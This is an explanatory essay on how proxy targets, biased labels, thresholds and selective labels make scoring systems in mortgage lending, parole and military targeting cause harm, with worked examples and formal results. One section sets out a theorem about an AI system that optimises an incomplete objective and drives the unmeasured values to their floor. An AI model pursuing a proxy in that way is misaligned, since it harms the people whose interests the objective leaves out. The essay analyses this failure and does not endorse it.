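# Automated decision systems in mortgage lending, parole and military targeting: how objectives that miss the goal cause harm

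## What these systems decide and what they are built to predict

Automated decision systems are computer programs that score, rank or classify people, places or cases to help an institution decide what to do about them. Mortgage lenders use them to judge whether an applicant will repay. Judges and parole boards use them to estimate whether someone will commit another crime after release, and armed forces use them to pick out people, vehicles and buildings to attack. Most of these programs are decision support systems, in which the software produces a score or recommendation and a person formally decides.

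Automated decision systems need something they can count, so designers build them around whatever is on record. A lender wants to make sound loans, but its files record missed payments. A parole board wants public safety and fair release, but it has records of arrests. A commander wants to strike only lawful military targets, but has an archive of images that analysts once marked as targets. People can get hurt where the records differ from what the decision is meant to achieve.

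### From a goal to an action

All three fields follow roughly the same steps. The steps are clearest in mortgage lending because Fannie Mae, the government-backed company that buys home loans from US lenders, publishes a good deal about its program, Desktop Underwriter.

The goal of a mortgage lending decision is a loan that the borrower can afford and that doesn't lose money. Nobody can know in advance whether a loan will meet that goal, so the designers choose a target variable (also known as the label), the recorded outcome that the model will learn to predict. Desktop Underwriter's target variable is a "credit event", the term that Schwartz and Threadgill (2024) use in *Enhancing the Credit Risk Assessment to Provide Greater Certainty in Lending*, their company paper on version 12.0.

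A proxy is a target variable that stands in for something nobody can record directly. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of scores for defendants awaiting trial. The court cares about crime, but most crime goes unseen, so designers train on arrests or crime reports. Police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, so arrest records probably overstate offending by Black defendants relative to white defendants. This is label bias, in which the link between the proxy and the true outcome differs between groups and the errors fall unevenly.

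*An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) uses Y* for the outcome of interest and Ỹ for the measured outcome. For a loan, Y* is whether the applicant will repay, and Ỹ is a record of late or missed payments. The model estimates the average of Ỹ among people with the same characteristics, but the lender wants the average of Y*.

Sources disagree about how much this matters. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) states that more data cannot repair a poor target variable. Rambachan and colleagues argue that as long as the proxy Ỹ carries some signal about the intended outcome Y*, a well-meaning planner should still train on it and correct for the bias afterwards, for instance by setting a different cut-off for the disadvantaged group. Their argument holds, but the size of the correction has to come from what the planner already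 believes about the link between Ỹ and Y*, because the training data contain only Ỹ. The two positions are therefore closer than they look, since a planner can use a biased proxy if they know how biased it is and want to correct it.

Convenience is a large part of why model builders choose loose proxies. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, point out that institutions collect most of their data for administrative purposes such as billing, and that model builders later use what is available. Guerdan (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose what to predict. They considered validity, meaning whether the variable measures the right thing, alongside simplicity, predictability, portability and the resources required. Some switched targets when the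 first proved too hard to predict. None of them worked in lending, courts or defence, but the pressures there are probably similar.

The model then learns from past cases, called training data, which are rarely a fair sample. A lender sees repayment only for the people it approved, so it doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. This problem is known as selective labels.

Training also needs an objective, the quantity that the system should predict well or maximise. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe it as a mathematical expression whose value is large when the model does badly and small when it does well; training adjusts the model's numbers until that value is low. The objective includes the weights on different kinds of error, so two systems with the same target variable can have different objectives.

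Schwartz and Threadgill report two measures that Fannie Mae uses to judge its own model. Rank order measures whether loans that go bad were rated worse than loans that don't. Accuracy compares the predicted level of credit events in a set of loans with the actual level. Version 12.0 did 14 percent better than its predecessor on rank order and improved about 4.5-fold on accuracy. Both measures are based on credit events, so neither counts families who were denied a loan they would have repaid.

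The trained model turns the facts about a new case into a score. Fannie Mae's *B3-2-03, Risk Factors Evaluated by DU* (2025) lists inputs such as payment history, the size of the down payment, savings left after closing and debt relative to income, and notes how most of them track risk. A good score is calibrated, meaning that among people with a 30 percent score, about 30 percent go on to have the recorded outcome. Because calibration is measured against recorded outcomes, a score can be perfectly calibrated for arrests and still be badly wrong about crime.

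A threshold then turns the score into a decision. Liu and colleagues say the threshold can come from a limit on resources or a judgement about which error is worse. If a parole board counts a wrongful release as four times as bad as a wrongful refusal, it should refuse release once the risk passes 20 percent, because at that point the two expected harms are equal (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). If it counts the errors as equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. The board cannot determine from the data which weighting is right. The Public Safety Assessment is a widely used pretrial tool, and Liu and colleagues also found that a table for converting its scores into release decisions has circulated among US courts without any clear account of how the table's thresholds were set.

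Thresholds also change over time. In mid-2022, after its loan portfolio had deteriorated, Fannie Mae changed how Desktop Underwriter makes recommendations. It did so again in early 2023 because it expected the housing market to cool further. An applicant with the same finances could therefore get a different recommendation from one year to the next.

The last steps are the action and the human sign-off. Desktop Underwriter's recommendations range from "Approve/Eligible" down to "Refer with Caution", which Fannie Mae's *B3-2-07* (2019) ties to a greater risk of serious delinquency. Under Fannie Mae's *B3-2-01, General Information on DU* (2021), the lender must still check the borrower's information and make its own decision to approve or decline the application. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it, can make this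 sign-off less effective.

The table compares the three fields. A false positive is a person or place that the system wrongly flags as having a trait, such as a borrower labelled a bad risk who would have repaid, a prisoner labelled dangerous who is harmless, or a family home labelled a military target. A false negative is a person or place that has the trait but that the system does not flag.

| | Mortgages | Parole and sentencing | Military targeting |
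|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Sound lending to people who can carry the loan | Public safety with fair release | Attacks on lawful military targets only |
| What is on record | Late and missed payments on loans the lender made | New arrests, convictions and returns to prison among people at liberty | Images, signals and movements, plus analysts' past judgements of what was a target |
| What the system optimises | Accurate prediction of delinquency | Accurate prediction of re-arrest or reconviction | Resemblance to known targets |
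| Who bears a false positive | The applicant, who gets no loan or a dearer one | The prisoner, who stays inside, and the prisoner's family | Civilians in or near the place attacked |
| Who bears a false negative | The lender or guarantor, and the borrower who loses the home | Victims of the new crime | Soldiers and civilians whom the missed fighter later attacks |
| Does anyone discover the error? | A bad loan shows up within a few years; a wrong refusal almost never does | A wrong release shows up if police make an arrest; a wrong refusal almost never does | A wrong strike comes to light only if someone investigates; a missed target, only if it later attacks |

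The bottom row deserves the most attention. A borrower who is refused a loan cannot show that they would have repaid it, and a prisoner who is denied parole cannot show that they would not have reoffended. Lenders and parole boards therefore see only the errors they make by being too lenient, and if they correct only those, they will tend to become stricter. In targeting, the strike may have killed the person best placed to contest a false positive.

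### How far each field has automated

Automation has gone furthest in mortgage lending. Around two thirds of US mortgages in 2023 were underwritten with Fannie Mae's system or the equivalent from its sister company Freddie Mac, according to *Automated Underwriting and Housing Market Dynamics* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025). Some consumer lenders handle most cases without any human involvement. Wang and colleagues report that Upstart, an online lender, claims 73 percent of its loans are fully automated.

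The history of the two mortgage systems also shows that deriving new rules from data changed lending much more than automating existing ones. Both systems arrived in the mid-1990s. Fannie Mae's early version applied the company's existing manual rules faster. Freddie Mac's used new rules derived from data on past loans, and it accepted some borrowers with debt payments as high as 72 percent of income, when manual guidelines typically stopped at 36 percent. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared early adopters of the two systems and found that automation cut the time from application to closing by only about two days, but lenders that adopted Freddie Mac's system increased their lending at high loan-to-income ratios by 17 percent.

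Courts and parole boards use actuarial risk scores, which estimate a person's risk from how people with similar records behaved in the past. Many can be filled in by hand, with points for factors such as age and previous convictions. Others, such as COMPAS, are commercial products with many more inputs. According to a 2019 count cited by Liu and colleagues, over 60 percent of Americans live in places where judges see a risk score when deciding on release before trial. That figure does not cover parole or sentencing. The scores are advisory, so a judge deciding on pretrial release can still release the defendant outright, attach conditions, set bail or order detention, and a parole board likewise makes its own decision.

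Military decision support systems are harder to describe because armed forces publish far less about them than Fannie Mae does about mortgages. Broadly, the software combines drone video, satellite images, intercepted communications and other intelligence, flags whatever resembles known targets, and sends a list to analysts and commanders for approval. The US military's Maven is the best-known example. Officially, a human approves each attack, but how long that person spends on the review and what they examine vary a great deal and are often secret.

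The systems also differ in whether they predict the future or infer something about the present, which limits how far findings from one field apply to another. Wang and colleagues built their critique around systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future outcome and base a decision about that person on the prediction. Mortgage and parole scores fit this description, or nearly do. A targeting system usually infers something about the present, such as whether a man is a fighter or a building is a weapons store. No later event shows whether the system was right, as default does for a loan, so there may never be a reliable label to train it on or check it against.

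### Two gaps

People often say that a system "has the wrong objective" when they mean one of two different things. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes them by whose goals the system fails to serve.

The direct gap is the difference between a system's objective and what the institution deploying it wants. In Korinek and Balwit's example, a developer who wants a hiring tool free of racial bias leaves race out of the data, but the tool infers it from names, addresses and schools and is still biased. A parole board has much the same problem when it wants less crime but gets a forecast of arrests.

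The social gap is the difference between what the institution wants and what is good for the people affected. One example is a developer whose recommendation model succeeds in keeping users on a social network, and who leaves it running after he learns that it increases political polarisation. Wang and colleagues give a more everyday example of police who want to write as many speeding tickets as possible, while society wants safer roads.

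In mortgage lending, the social gap can open without anyone behaving badly. When Freddie Mac's new rules let households borrow more, each loan may have been sound by the lender's standards, but house prices rose where lenders that adopted the rules early were active. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan estimate that a rise of 4.4 percentage points in those lenders' market share pushed local prices up by 3.9 percent by 2000, which offset part of the promised gain in affordability.

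Direct and social gaps need different remedies. An institution has good reason to close a direct gap once it notices one, and better engineering may be enough. Closing a social gap takes outside pressure, usually law, because the institution may have no reason to do it on its own. A more accurate model can make matters worse by serving the institution's aim more efficiently. One existing legal tool is disparate impact, a theory under which a neutral rule can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, without proof of intent.

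### Five sources of harm

A system can also do damage with both gaps closed. Rudner and Toner note that a well-specified objective can still cause harm, for example when the system fails for some unrelated reason. So when something goes wrong, there are at least five places to look:

1. The target variable is wrong: a score trained on arrests rates a man as riskier because police patrol his street more, though he is no likelier than anyone else to commit a crime.
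2. The data are wrong or stale: a county introduces services that reduce re-arrest before trial, but its model has learned from the years before and goes on overestimating everyone's risk.
3. The threshold or the error weights are badly set: some places using the Public Safety Assessment have less than a tenth of the violent reoffending found in its training data, so Wang and colleagues consider its cut-offs for detention far too strict there.
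4. People misuse the output: an officer approves a strike on a flagged building although a second video feed shows children going in.
5. The goal itself is disputed or harmful: a parole system predicts reoffending well and the state uses it to keep people locked up, when many citizens think prison should be preparing them for release.

Real cases combine these problems. In the Public Safety Assessment example, the threshold problem began as a data problem, since the cut-offs might have been reasonable in places that resembled the training data. Asking what would have to change for the harm to stop helps separate the two. Local data and a new cut-off could correct the over-detention where the tool was used, as measured by re-arrest. They would not help the man on the heavily patrolled street, because the local data would also consist of arrests.

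## Formal results on optimising a substitute for the goal

The case of the man on the heavily policed street illustrates a general result that follows from one line of algebra. Let Y* be the true outcome, equal to 1 if a released person commits a new offence and 0 if not. Let Y be the recorded proxy (Ỹ in Rambachan and colleagues' notation), equal to 1 if police arrest that person and 0 if not. The score estimates the chance that Y equals 1, given the facts x on the person's file.

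Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, begin with the simplifying assumption that police never arrest anyone who has done nothing. An arrest then requires both an offence and a detection, so:

P(Y = 1 | x) = q(x) × P(Y* = 1 | x)

Here q(x) is the chance that an offence by someone with file x leads to an arrest. A model trained on arrests learns to estimate the left-hand side. More data and better methods improve that estimate, and at best the model's scores are perfectly calibrated to Y. The chance of a new offence is the score divided by q(x), but arrest records contain no information about q(x), because a person who offends undetected looks the same in them as a person who doesn't offend.

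If q(x) were the same for everyone, every score would be too low by the same factor. People would still be in the right order, and a lower threshold would correct the decisions. When q(x) differs from one group to another, the order can be wrong, and lowering the threshold doesn't fix that.

### Two districts

Suppose two districts, Northside and Southside, each have 1,000 people on release, and 300 people in each will reoffend. An offence leads to arrest half the time in Northside and a quarter of the time in Southside, so police arrest 150 people in Northside and 75 in Southside. A model perfectly calibrated to arrests gives Northside residents a score of 15 percent and Southside residents 7.5 percent. A court that detains anyone above 10 percent will detain everyone from Northside and release everyone from Southside, although the two groups are equally likely to reoffend.

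The court is unknowingly applying a different threshold for the risk of offending in each district, because a 10 percent chance of arrest means a 20 percent chance of an offence in Northside and a 40 percent chance in Southside. To hold both districts to the 20 percent standard, the court would need to set the cut-off for the chance of arrest at 10 percent in Northside and 5 percent in Southside, which it could work out only if it knew the detection rates.

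The score would appear perfectly accurate in any test against arrest records. This is probably why Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, say that bias from mismeasured proxies is harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias.

Fogliato and colleagues admit that their assumption of no false arrests is implausible, and dropping it can make things worse. If police also arrest 5 percent of the 700 Northside residents who do nothing wrong, the recorded rate there rises from 15 to 18.5 percent with no change in offending.

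Whether a two-to-one difference in detection is realistic depends on the crime. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, while Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that unequal enforcement isn't a major factor in arrests. Lower-level offences make up most arrests, so a score trained on arrests for any offence is more exposed to unequal detection than one trained on arrests for violence.

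The same algebra can show how much hidden offending it would take to overturn a finding. Fogliato and colleagues applied it to COMPAS, which has a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate for Black defendants than for white defendants. A common defence of COMPAS is that these gaps follow arithmetically from unequal re-arrest rates. To test this, they assumed that the records for Black defendants are complete and that white defendants reoffend at the same rate, which would mean that 12 percent of white defendants reoffended without being caught. If the defence were right, the gaps should shrink under these assumptions. Instead, they grew for most ways of spreading the hidden reoffenders across high and low scores, and the two gaps can't both shrink. Nobody knows whether the 12 percent figure is close to the truth, so the result is evidence of how fragile the defence is, but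 it doesn't establish how well COMPAS predicts actual reoffending.

A blood test can reveal disease that no doctor has diagnosed, a kind of check that criminal justice lacks. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that predicts diagnosed diabetes from age, race and body mass index. When blood tests were counted as well as diagnoses, the model's scores were too low for every group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Including race as an input was not enough to correct the error.

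### Measurement and prediction

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) splits the building of a score into two steps. The measurement step relates the recorded outcome, Y, to the outcome of interest, Y*. In the prediction step, designers train a model on the result. They can test its predictions on cases held back from training, but they can't test the measurement step that way because nobody has Y* to compare it with. Designers often leave the measurement step unstated, but training a model directly on arrests still assumes that Y and Y* are the same.

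A thought experiment, the Oracle Test, helps to separate the steps. It consists of working out which problems would remain if a model predicted the proxy perfectly. In the two districts, such a model would identify in advance the 225 people police will arrest, but it would still miss the reoffenders who are not arrested, 150 in Northside and 225 in Southside.

The harm depends on the pattern of the recording errors. Random noise does the least damage, because a model can still learn the right average from noisy labels. If police miss half of all offences everywhere, the scores are biased, but by the same amount for everyone who offends. The most harmful errors vary with a person's characteristics, as they do with district in the example. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard prove a version of this for linear regression in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction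 with Proxy Outcomes* (2024). If the recording error is correlated with an input, the model's errors about the true outcome will generally be correlated with that input too, and its average squared error will be larger than that of a model trained on the true outcomes.

Guerdan and colleagues also draw a causal diagram that links the facts on file, the information only the human decision-maker has, the decision, the proxy and the true outcome. It matters a great deal whether the diagram has an arrow from the decision to the outcome. Loans and pretrial release both have one, since a person can default only on a loan they received. That arrow opens the way to four more sources of error:

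- the decision itself changes the outcome (intervention effects);
- outcomes are missing for people who were turned down (selective labels);
- past officials did not choose people at random (selection bias);
- those officials may have relied on information that never reached the file and that also affects the outcome (confounding).

Guerdan and colleagues don't discuss targeting, but under their distinction it is mostly a case where the decision doesn't affect what is being predicted. Whether a man is a fighter doesn't depend on whether a commander decides to strike him. In principle, this removes the four extra problems and leaves measurement error, which may be severe because the label is often an earlier analyst's opinion.

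Researchers have mostly ignored the difference between the recorded label and the true outcome when studying how people work with these tools. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on human decisions with algorithmic help and found that 66 treated the two as the same. Participants in these experiments are scored as mistaken even if they overrule the algorithm for a good reason, such as knowing that the label is misleading.

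### When more information makes a score worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that adding an input to a model trained on a proxy can make its predictions of the true outcome worse. Designers often add inputs to improve a weak score, assuming that useful ones will improve the predictions and useless ones will do no harm.

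Suppose a designer is considering whether to add a feature Z, such as neighbourhood. Compare people who are alike on every other input. Let V be the variance that Z adds to their predictions, and let C be the covariance between those predictions and the true outcome Y*. Adding Z changes the mean squared error on the true outcome by:

V − 2C

V can't be negative, so changing the predictions always adds some error through V. Adding Z makes the score better at predicting the truth only if C is more than half of V. If C is zero or negative, and Z changes the predictions at all, adding Z makes the score worse at predicting the truth, however much it improves the prediction of arrests.

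This leads to a sign criterion for a single feature that enters the model linearly. Designers should leave the feature out if, among people with the same other inputs, it is correlated with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. They can calculate the correlation with the proxy from their data, but for the correlation with the true outcome they have to rely on an assumption about how the world works.

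Policing can easily make a feature predict arrest and crime in opposite directions. Suppose two men have identical arrest records but one lives in a heavily policed area, and that where people live has little effect on how much crime they commit. Where there are more police, it takes fewer offences to build up the same record, so the man from the heavily policed area has probably committed fewer crimes and will probably commit fewer in future. But he is more likely to be arrested again, so adding his neighbourhood to a model that predicts arrests raises his risk score when it should lower it.

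Zanger-Tishler and colleagues simulated this with five variables: the level of policing in a neighbourhood, and a person's criminal behaviour and arrests in each of two periods. Each variable had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They fixed three effects at 0.4 (policing on arrests, behaviour on arrests, and past behaviour on later behaviour) and varied β, the effect of neighbourhood on behaviour.

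When β is zero, the errors can be worked out by hand from those settings. A model that uses only past arrests has a typical error (root mean squared error) of 0.97 in predicting new arrests, and adding neighbourhood reduces it to 0.91. But adding neighbourhood also raises the error in predicting behaviour from 0.99 to 1.07, which is worse than the 1.00 from guessing the average for everybody. The model with neighbourhood mainly predicts policing, because it puts almost five times as much weight on the neighbourhood as on the person's own record.

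With the same settings, the simpler model performs better on behaviour whenever β is below 0.25, but the sign criterion detects this only when β is below about 0.06. Between those values, neighbourhood passes the sign test because it is correlated with arrests and behaviour in the same direction, yet including it still makes the model worse on behaviour because its correlation with behaviour is too weak.

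The team then used real records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. One model used age and number of past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The re-arrests were real, but there was no data on actual reoffending, so the team simulated it under different assumptions about ρ, the link between district and offending for people of the same age and record. A 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43 percent chance of reoffending outside the heavily policed districts. If ρ is −1, the same person has a 21 percent chance inside one.

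The researchers measured accuracy by how often a model ranks a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender. Accuracy ranged from roughly 68 to 74 percent. The simpler model did better when ρ was negative, and the fuller model when ρ was sufficiently positive. A court can't use the simulation to choose between the models, because it doesn't know ρ. But the simulation does show that higher accuracy on re-arrest is not by itself a reason to prefer the fuller model. The researchers found the same pattern in data on a health-care algorithm that predicts costs instead of medical need.

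In the two-district example, district is correlated with arrest but unrelated to offending, so a designer should leave it out. Everyone then gets a score of 11.25 percent, and the court detains all 2,000 people, 1,400 of whom would not have reoffended. Leaving out a feature can remove an unfair difference between groups, but the threshold is still based on arrests.

Mikhaeil and colleagues think designers can do better than leaving the feature out. They treat offending as an unseen quantity, model how offending and neighbourhood together produce arrests, and use that model to estimate offending from the arrests. In the simulated arrest example, this predicts behaviour more accurately than dropping neighbourhood does. But the analyst needs good estimates, from outside the data, of how neighbourhood relates to behaviour and how strongly behaviour leads to arrest. A designer needs much the same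 facts to apply the sign criterion. When they aren't available, Mikhaeil and colleagues recommend running the model under a range of assumptions to see how much the predictions change. That seems right, and if the predictions change a lot, the court's records can't support the decision.

Using several proxies is better than using one only if their errors differ. A parole board could test a score on re-arrest, reconviction and return to prison, but all three depend on where the police patrol. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) warns that a model can do well on acceptable proxies while also strongly predicting something it should not predict, such as race. A tester who checks only accuracy on the acceptable proxies would approve such a model.

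### When a system pursues the proxy

So far the score has only been a bad guide to the world. A system that acts on the world to increase a flawed objective can do a different kind of damage, and the best-known formal treatment is by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Their model rests on these assumptions:

- The world has a number of attributes that people value, and more of any one is better if the others stay the same.
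- Resources are limited, and every attribute uses some of them up.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall.
- The system's objective counts only some of the attributes, and it never changes.
- The system keeps changing the world until its objective is as high as it can go.

Under these assumptions, if the process settles down, every attribute that the objective omits ends up at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the system could score higher by reducing it and using the freed resources to increase an attribute that the objective includes, so the process would not yet have settled.

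One example is a system that recommends content on a website. People value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and overall value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 16, and the objective counts only revenue and engagement. At first the total rises, reaching its maximum of 20 when all four are at 5. But the system can still increase revenue and engagement, so it continues until they are each about 7.1 and the other two are at zero, assuming neither can go below zero. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

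For their main theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called compactness. Roughly, for any chosen level of true value, every state of the world far enough from the current one either requires more resources than are available or falls below that level. They prove that under this condition, optimising the incomplete objective eventually pushes true value below any chosen level, provided the lowest possible value of some omitted attribute is low enough. Diminishing returns to every attribute, together with some technical conditions, guarantee compactness.

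In the philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth accepts the result about floors but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining when proxies fail, partly because it is too weak. Suppose people value happiness x and beauty y equally, the limit on resources is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, neither can fall below zero, and the system maximises only happiness. It ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. Starting from 3 units of each, total value drops from 6 to 4.25. Starting from 2 of each, it rises from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

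Compactness is also too strong an assumption, because it excludes any measure of value that has a lower limit. An incomplete objective can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes two replacement conditions. Minimal Balance requires that at least one omitted attribute is above its floor in the best achievable state. When this holds, maximising the proxy can't produce the best outcome. Actual Balance requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and that every achievable state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. When this holds, maximising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than if the system had done nothing.

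Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, since the only other step is the result about floors. It is still an improvement, because it turns an abstract condition into a question people can answer about a particular institution: would losing this completely be worse than what we have now? To answer, they only need to compare some outcomes with the present, without putting exact numbers on value.

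All these results describe where the process ends up, but not how long it takes to get there. They also fit best when the proxy is one part of what people value, as advertising revenue is for a website's owner. Arrests are only correlated with crime, and aren't part of public safety in that sense. Neth shows that the result about floors extends to proxies that are only correlated with the goal, and notes that such correlations often break down once someone starts to optimise the proxy.

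Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest preventing the system from changing the omitted attributes, or having people revise the objective at regular intervals. Neth replies that both remedies require people to measure the omitted attributes, which they usually left out because they couldn't measure them. Neth instead suggests stopping the optimisation when things start to get worse. This is less demanding, but somebody still has to notice the decline, and a parole board that never learns about its wrongful refusals would not notice it.

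### Fixed scores and active search

The table applies the assumptions to the three fields.

| Assumption | Mortgages | Parole | Military targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The objective omits something people value | Yes: loans for people who would have repaid | Yes: the liberty of prisoners who would not reoffend | Yes, if it measures only resemblance to known targets: civilian lives |
| Gains on the objective eventually use up what it omits | Yes: past some point, fewer defaults mean fewer loans | Yes: fewer re-arrests mean more people in prison | Often: more targets from the same staff mean less time to check each one |
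| Losing the omitted thing completely would be worse than today | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The objective never changes | No, but Fannie Mae's revisions still aim at credit events | Varies by state and tool | Mostly secret |
| The software acts on the world to raise its objective | No | No | Usually no: it produces a list for people to approve |

The theorem does not apply directly to the last row. A mortgage or parole score is fixed once training ends, and it rates each person without acting to reduce defaults or arrests. The error in the Southside score is serious, but the software does nothing to increase it. If detection rates and offending stay the same, the score will be 22.5 percentage points too low both this year and next.

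Training is also a search, but over possible models rather than states of the world. In the simulation by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, choosing the model with the lower error on arrests meant choosing the one with the higher error on behaviour. The damage from that choice is limited to one bad model, which designers can replace.

People can optimise a substitute for the goal even when their software does not. Suppose a parole board uses software to score 1,000 applicants, whose risk of re-arrest is spread evenly between 0 and 60 percent, and the governor judges the board by how many of the people it releases are arrested again. If the board releases everyone below 30 percent, it frees 500 people and can expect 75 re-arrests. If it lowers the cut-off to 10 percent, it frees about 167 people and can expect about 8 re-arrests. Its record looks nine times better, but about 267 more people who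 would not have been re-arrested stay in prison. The board can improve its record further by releasing nobody. The software's risk scores are accurate and unchanged throughout.

A lender can do something similar by changing the records. If managers reward staff for keeping missed payments down, staff could move struggling borrowers onto new loans just before a payment falls due. Fewer missed payments would be recorded, but the loans would be no sounder, and a model trained on those records would rate such borrowers as safe.

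In military targeting, the pressure would come from a commander who wants a longer list of targets. Analysts can lengthen it by lowering the threshold for inclusion, but each name or building they add will resemble the known targets less than the ones before it.

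## Why an accurate prediction can still produce a bad decision

Decisions can be bad even when the model accurately predicts a target variable that matches the goal, as when every default is recorded and every new offence leads to an arrest. This can happen because the institution sees outcomes for only some of the people it judges, and because its decisions change what those people go on to do.

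### Outcomes that nobody sees

A small example shows how much selective labels, the missing outcomes of refused applicants and prisoners, can hide.

Suppose a thousand people apply for loans with identical files, showing the same income, debts and payment history. A loan officer interviews them all and approves 500, of whom 50 default. A model trained on the lender's records therefore predicts a 10 percent risk of default for anyone with that file.

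Those records don't show how many of the 500 people the officer refused would have defaulted. If she was perceptive and noticed signs of trouble that never reached the file, the number might be 150. A lender that then drops the interviews and approves everyone scoring below 15 percent will lend to all 1,000 people, expect 100 defaults and get 200. If she was prejudiced and refused people whose accents she disliked, perhaps only 50 of them would have defaulted. In that case the prediction of 100 defaults is right, and she turned away 450 people who would have repaid.

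Testing the model doesn't show which explanation is true, because the lender can test it only on approved borrowers, and 10 percent of them default, as the model predicts.

Retraining on newer data can entrench the mistake. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, construct an extreme case in which every applicant would repay. Applicants differ in one feature, which is +1 for 10 percent and −1 for the other 90 percent. The model multiplies this feature by a weight that can't be negative, and the lender approves anyone whose result is zero or more. If the lender could see every outcome, training would set the weight to zero and everyone would get a loan. But a lender that starts with any positive weight refuses the 90 percent and sees outcomes only for the others, who all repay. Retraining then pushes the weight to its maximum, and the model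 rates the refused applicants as worse risks than before. The model is artificially crude, since it can't represent the fact that everyone repays, but more data from approved borrowers would never correct the error.

### What analysts can recover

Even without the missing outcomes, analysts can work out the range of answers consistent with the data, a method statisticians call partial identification. In the loan example, anywhere from none to all of the 500 refused applicants might have defaulted, so the default rate for the whole thousand lies between 5 and 55 percent. That range is too wide to be much use. If the lender assumes that refused applicants are at least as likely to default as approved ones, and at most 1.5 times as likely, the range shrinks to between 10 and 12.5 percent. But if that assumption is wrong, the true rate can fall outside the range. In the example with the perceptive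 officer, refused applicants were three times as likely to default, and the true rate was 20 percent.

In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) applied this approach to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. They measured how often a credit score rated a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, where guessing would achieve 50 percent. If unfunded applicants were as likely to default as funded ones with the same file, the figure was 63.7 percent. If they might be up to 1.5 times as likely, it could be anywhere from 57.5 to 70.5 percent. The bank therefore can't tell from its own records whether the score is barely useful or fairly good.

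Some conclusions hold even when a lot of data is missing. Among funded applications, the score's mean squared error was 0.169 for people below the median income and 0.136 for people above it. Rambachan and colleagues calculated that this gap could disappear only if unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as funded ones with the same information on file. People who know the bank's lending can debate whether that is plausible. The conclusion also depends on how accuracy is measured, because the score ranked applicants about equally well in both income groups.

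Outside information can narrow the ranges. A lender might learn that someone it refused later defaulted on another company's loan. If a court assigns cases to judges at random, the people a lenient judge releases provide some evidence about those a strict judge detains.

It can be easier for a regulator to find out whether a better rule exists than how good the current one is. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) measures accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the difference in approval rates between two groups. For some existing yes-or-no rules, its method can construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. But to work out the full trade-off between accuracy and fairness, Liu, Molinari and Velez have to assume that people with missing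 outcomes are just like others with the same file, which fails in the example of the perceptive loan officer. The paper is a preliminary draft, and they haven't yet applied the method to real decisions.

The most direct remedy is to approve a few applicants at random and see whether they repay. Valdrighi and colleagues' method also needs something like this. It estimates a range for refused applicants' chances of repaying by looking at similar people whom the lender approved, which requires knowing how sharply those chances change from one applicant to the next. A lender with a fixed cut-off can't learn that from its approved borrowers alone. In a simulation where the researchers supplied this rate of change, 400 rounds of retraining narrowed the average range for refused applicants to between about 16 and 24 percent. A bank can afford some random approvals, but a parole board would struggle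 to defend releasing prisoners at random, and an army may not attack buildings at random to check whether it labelled them correctly.

### Risk and the effect of a decision

Even a complete set of outcomes would leave a parole board short of what it needs. A risk score estimates how likely someone is to reoffend, while the board has to choose between courses of action, each of which may change that likelihood. Suppose three prisoners apply for parole:

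| Prisoner | Chance of reoffending if released without support | Chance if released with supervision and drug treatment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 percent | 25 percent | 35 points |
| B | 30 percent | 28 percent | 2 points |
| C | 60 percent | 55 percent | 5 points |

A board that refuses anyone with a risk above 40 percent will release B and keep A and C in prison. But A, if released with treatment, would be less likely to reoffend than B. If the board has one treatment place, A should get it, but the board can't tell that from a score that is 60 percent for both A and C.

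Wang and colleagues give a similar example from education. One student may be likely to drop out because she is failing and another because his family is moving away, and extra tutoring will help only the first. They also point out that a prediction can direct attention to the wrong remedy. A court that asks who is likely to miss a hearing will tend to consider whom to detain, although reminders alone reduce missed hearings.

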